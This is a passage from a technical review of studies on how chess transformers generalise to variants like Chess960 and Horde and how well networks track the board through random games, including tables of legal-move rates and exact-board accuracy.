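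Castling would be a useful rule to test in Chess960. The king and rook finish on the same squares as in ordinary chess wherever they started, so a model that had only learned to castle from e1 would fail. Mészáros and colleagues give no separate figures for castling. Their analysis of first moves counts only pawn and knight moves as legal, although the Chess960 rules allow a player to castle immediately from some starting positions, for example when the king is on f1 and a rook is on g1. Even in full games, a model that never castled could still have a high legal-move rate.

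### Compositional generalisation or local rules

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the model shows compositional generalisation, meaning it can combine familiar parts in ways it has not seen before. A 2026 version of the work, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes the model's "rule-based reasoning" as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited.

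The claim is right in a weak sense. A model that recognised only whole positions could not make legal moves on as many as 97% of boards with extra queens. But a collection of local rules could produce the same result, as in Othello. Moving a knight from c1 to d3 requires a knight on c1, no piece of the same colour on d3, and a king that is safe afterwards. The two conditions about squares occur together in many of the 525 million training positions, whatever else is on the board. A model could learn them for this pair of squares alone, without any general idea of how knights move.

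King safety is harder to reduce to a few squares, because it can depend on a piece at the far end of any line through the king. A model built from local rules should therefore have the most trouble with pins, and pins are where this model failed in the puzzles. Local rules don't explain the errors with many knights as easily. On those boards, whether a knight move is legal nearly always depends on just two squares, and a model with complete local rules would get all of those moves right. This model's rules must either have gaps or be sensitive to other features of the position, such as how many pieces are on the board.

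To test whether a model has learned a general rule for how a piece moves or separate rules for particular squares, researchers need to put the piece on a square where it never stood in training. Horde, another variant that Mészáros and colleagues tested, does this with pawns. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black has the usual pieces and wins by capturing every pawn. Some of White's pawns start on the first rank, where no pawn can stand in ordinary chess. Legal moves by those pawns would be good evidence that the model had learned how pawns move in general, but the published legal-move rate for White, 94.7%, combines them with moves by other pawns.

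The study's evidence from training has a similar weakness. On one puzzle, Mészáros and colleagues mapped how much probability the model gave to moves from each square at three stages of training. The probability was spread almost evenly at first, then concentrated on the side to move's own pieces, and then on the correct knight. They take this as a sign of an "emergent compositional understanding of the game". But every correct answer in the training data moves one of the player's own pieces, so a network that learned only surface patterns would probably pick up this regularity early too. One puzzle is also very little evidence for a general order of learning.

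In tests on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 unusual puzzles, the model first learned to choose a legal move on the ordinary boards, then on the unusual ones. Later it gave nearly all its probability to legal moves on both. The training data contained only one move per position, so training did not directly reward the model for preferring a bad legal move to an illegal one. It still learned to separate legal from illegal moves, perhaps because a move that is bad in one position is the best in another.

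### Full games against engines and people

Mészáros and colleagues also had the model play 500 games of each variant against Stockfish at weak settings, levels 0 to 4. For Horde they used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports variants. They then let the model play on Lichess.

| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves against engines (%) | 99.92 | 99.36 | 95.96 |
| Score against engines (%) | 61 | 36 | 15 |
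| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Lichess players rated below it (%) | 48.5 | 42.9 | 8.4 |

They suggest that promotions may explain why the model sometimes moves illegally even in standard chess, since 0.29% of the positions it faced were of the kinds they had removed from training. These positions can account for only a small part of the 0.08% error rate, because if the model fails on about 3% of them, they would contribute 0.009 percentage points. The model must also make occasional illegal moves in ordinary positions, too rarely for a sample of 1,000 to reveal them reliably.

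In Chess960, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side before the model started playing. By then many pieces had probably reached more normal squares, which may be why the model's legal-move rate was higher in these games than on the starting positions. Its strength still dropped sharply, from 115 rating points above Stockfish level 2 in standard chess to 124 points below it in Chess960.

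The model's Lichess rating is almost as high in Chess960 as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues think this is because people rely partly on memorised openings and so play worse in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any position. That is plausible, but the opponents were not comparable. Only 14% of the rated games in standard chess (bullet, the fastest format) were against people, compared with 57% in Chess960. The model scored 30% against Chess960 opponents with an average rating of 2041, which would normally suggest a rating near 1900 rather than the 1571 it received. It probably met a few very strong programs and many much weaker players, so the two ratings are poor evidence about human opponents.

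Horde changes Black's goal, and the model had no information about this change. The model came last but won some games. The paper's text reports 76 wins in 250 games as Black, but its results table implies that 76 is the total, with 31 wins as White and 45 as Black. Capturing material is usually good in ordinary chess and is also how Black wins at Horde, so the patterns the model learned from ordinary chess could account for most of its wins as Black.

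General-purpose language models can also play worse under changed rules even when they are told about the change. Co and Konuganti, in *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a variant in which a capture also blows up the adjacent pieces. On average, the models' moves reduced their winning chances by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the atomic rules as under standard rules in the same positions. More computation spent on reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The size of the gap partly reflects the choice of positions, since Co and Konuganti picked ones in which a familiar pattern is a trap.

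### Tracking the board through random games

In *Chess-World-Model*, a network reads one token per move and outputs 75 labels after each move. Sixty-four give the contents of the squares. The other 11 give whose turn it is, castling and en passant rights, the current move number, and the number of turns since the last capture or pawn move. A prediction counts as exact only if all 75 labels are right.

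The training and validation data are 10 million human games from Lichess. There are three test sets of 10,000 games: new human games, games of uniformly random legal moves, and the same random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. The cut is important because random games last 328 turns on average, compared with 69 for human games.

The study compares a transformer with three recurrent networks (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet), which keep a running summary of the game. Each model comes in four sizes, from about 3 million to about 40 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of positions that the largest version of each model predicted exactly.

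| Network | Human games | Random games, human length | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 |
| SLiCE | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 |

The networks are all nearly perfect on human games, with almost no difference between them, but they differ more clearly on random games. The transformer's error rate rises from 0.04% on human games to 2.62% on random games of similar length, because it has trouble with positions unlike those in human games. Unfamiliar moves don't explain the increase, since every move in the random games also occurs somewhere in the training data. New positions alone don't explain it either, since about 77% of the positions in the human test games never occur in training, and the transformer still gets 99.95% of those right.

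Smaller transformers do much worse than recurrent networks of similar size. With about 8 million parameters and two layers, the transformer is exact on 74.4% of positions from human games, compared with 96.6% to 99.1% for the recurrent networks. This fits the earlier point that a transformer has to compute the board in a fixed number of steps. At the largest size, with six layers, the transformer does better than SLiCE on random games of human length. The study trained only one final network of each kind and size, so small differences in ranking could be due to chance in training.

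### Right squares and right boards

Most board probes are scored by the share of squares they get right, which can make a model's board representation look much more accurate than it is. If a probe gets each square right with probability p, and errors on different squares are independent, it gets the whole board right with probability p⁶⁴.

| Squares right | Whole boards right, if errors are independent |
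|---|---|
| 97% | 14% |
| 99% | 53% |
| 99.6% | 77% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

At 99% accuracy per square, almost half the boards contain an error. Balogh and Jelasity's probe reached 97.0% on their Lichess model, which would mean that only one board in seven was completely right.

These figures somewhat understate accuracy because errors cluster in the same positions. In the full-length random games, the transformer in *Chess-World-Model* gets 99.33% of the 75 labels per position right. If errors were independent, it would get every label right in 60% of positions, but it does so in 73%. Positions with at least one error have 1.9 wrong labels on average, about as many as one misplaced piece produces.

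Errors also cluster within games. In random games of human length, the transformer gets 97.38% of positions exactly right, and 76.6% of games contain no errors. Only about 16% would be error-free if errors were independent across positions. Such clustering would be expected if a misplaced piece often stays misplaced for several moves.

Exact accuracy can also be too strict, because it requires both counters to be right even though neither affects how the pieces may move. The networks often get the counters wrong in long games. In full-length random games, Gated DeltaNet gets all 64 squares right in 87.4% of positions, compared with 81.3% for the transformer, but it comes last on exact accuracy because it gets both counters right only 65.9% of the time. After 500 turns, no network gets every label right in any position, although each still gets more than 93% of its labels right. Human games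 that long are so rare that the training data probably contains almost no move numbers that high.

### Update or read-out

Working out the board and reading out a legal move both get worse on unusual positions. The model that receives the board makes illegal moves in about 3% of positions with extra pieces or shuffled starts. The transformer that has to work out the board gets it wrong in 2.6% of positions in random games of human length. These similar percentages measure different things. Many wrong squares don't affect the chosen move, so 2.6% overstates how many illegal moves the board errors would cause. The 3% understates errors in reading out moves because it covers only the model's top-ranked move, which is often a safe pawn push.

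The long random games are better evidence that updating the board is the weaker step. The transformer is exact on 99.99% of positions in the first 20 turns, 89.8% between turns 80 and 100, and 80.0% between turns 160 and 180. A model that receives the board doesn't have to reconstruct it from a list of moves, so a longer game can't reduce its accuracy in this way. Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model also failed more often as random openings got longer, which is consistent with errors accumulating as the model updates the board.

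The two studies trained their networks differently, and both made the task easier than learning from move lists alone. Mészáros and colleagues supply a perfect board, whereas the later layers of a move-list model have to work from an internal board that may be wrong or imprecise. *Chess-World-Model* gives its networks the correct board after every move during training, whereas Karvonen's models had to infer the board from the moves. The networks also differ in size, with 270 million parameters in the first study and about 37 million in the largest transformer in the second. They were tested on boards that were unusual in different ways, such as having an extra queen or following a hundred random moves.

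Testing both kinds of model on the same boards would remove much of this uncertainty. Mészáros and colleagues have released their trained model, and the random games from *Chess-World-Model* are public, so someone could give the model each position from those games as a FEN string and count its illegal moves. If it still played legally about 99% of the time late in the random games, where the trackers' boards are often wrong, the read-out could hardly be the main source of the failures.
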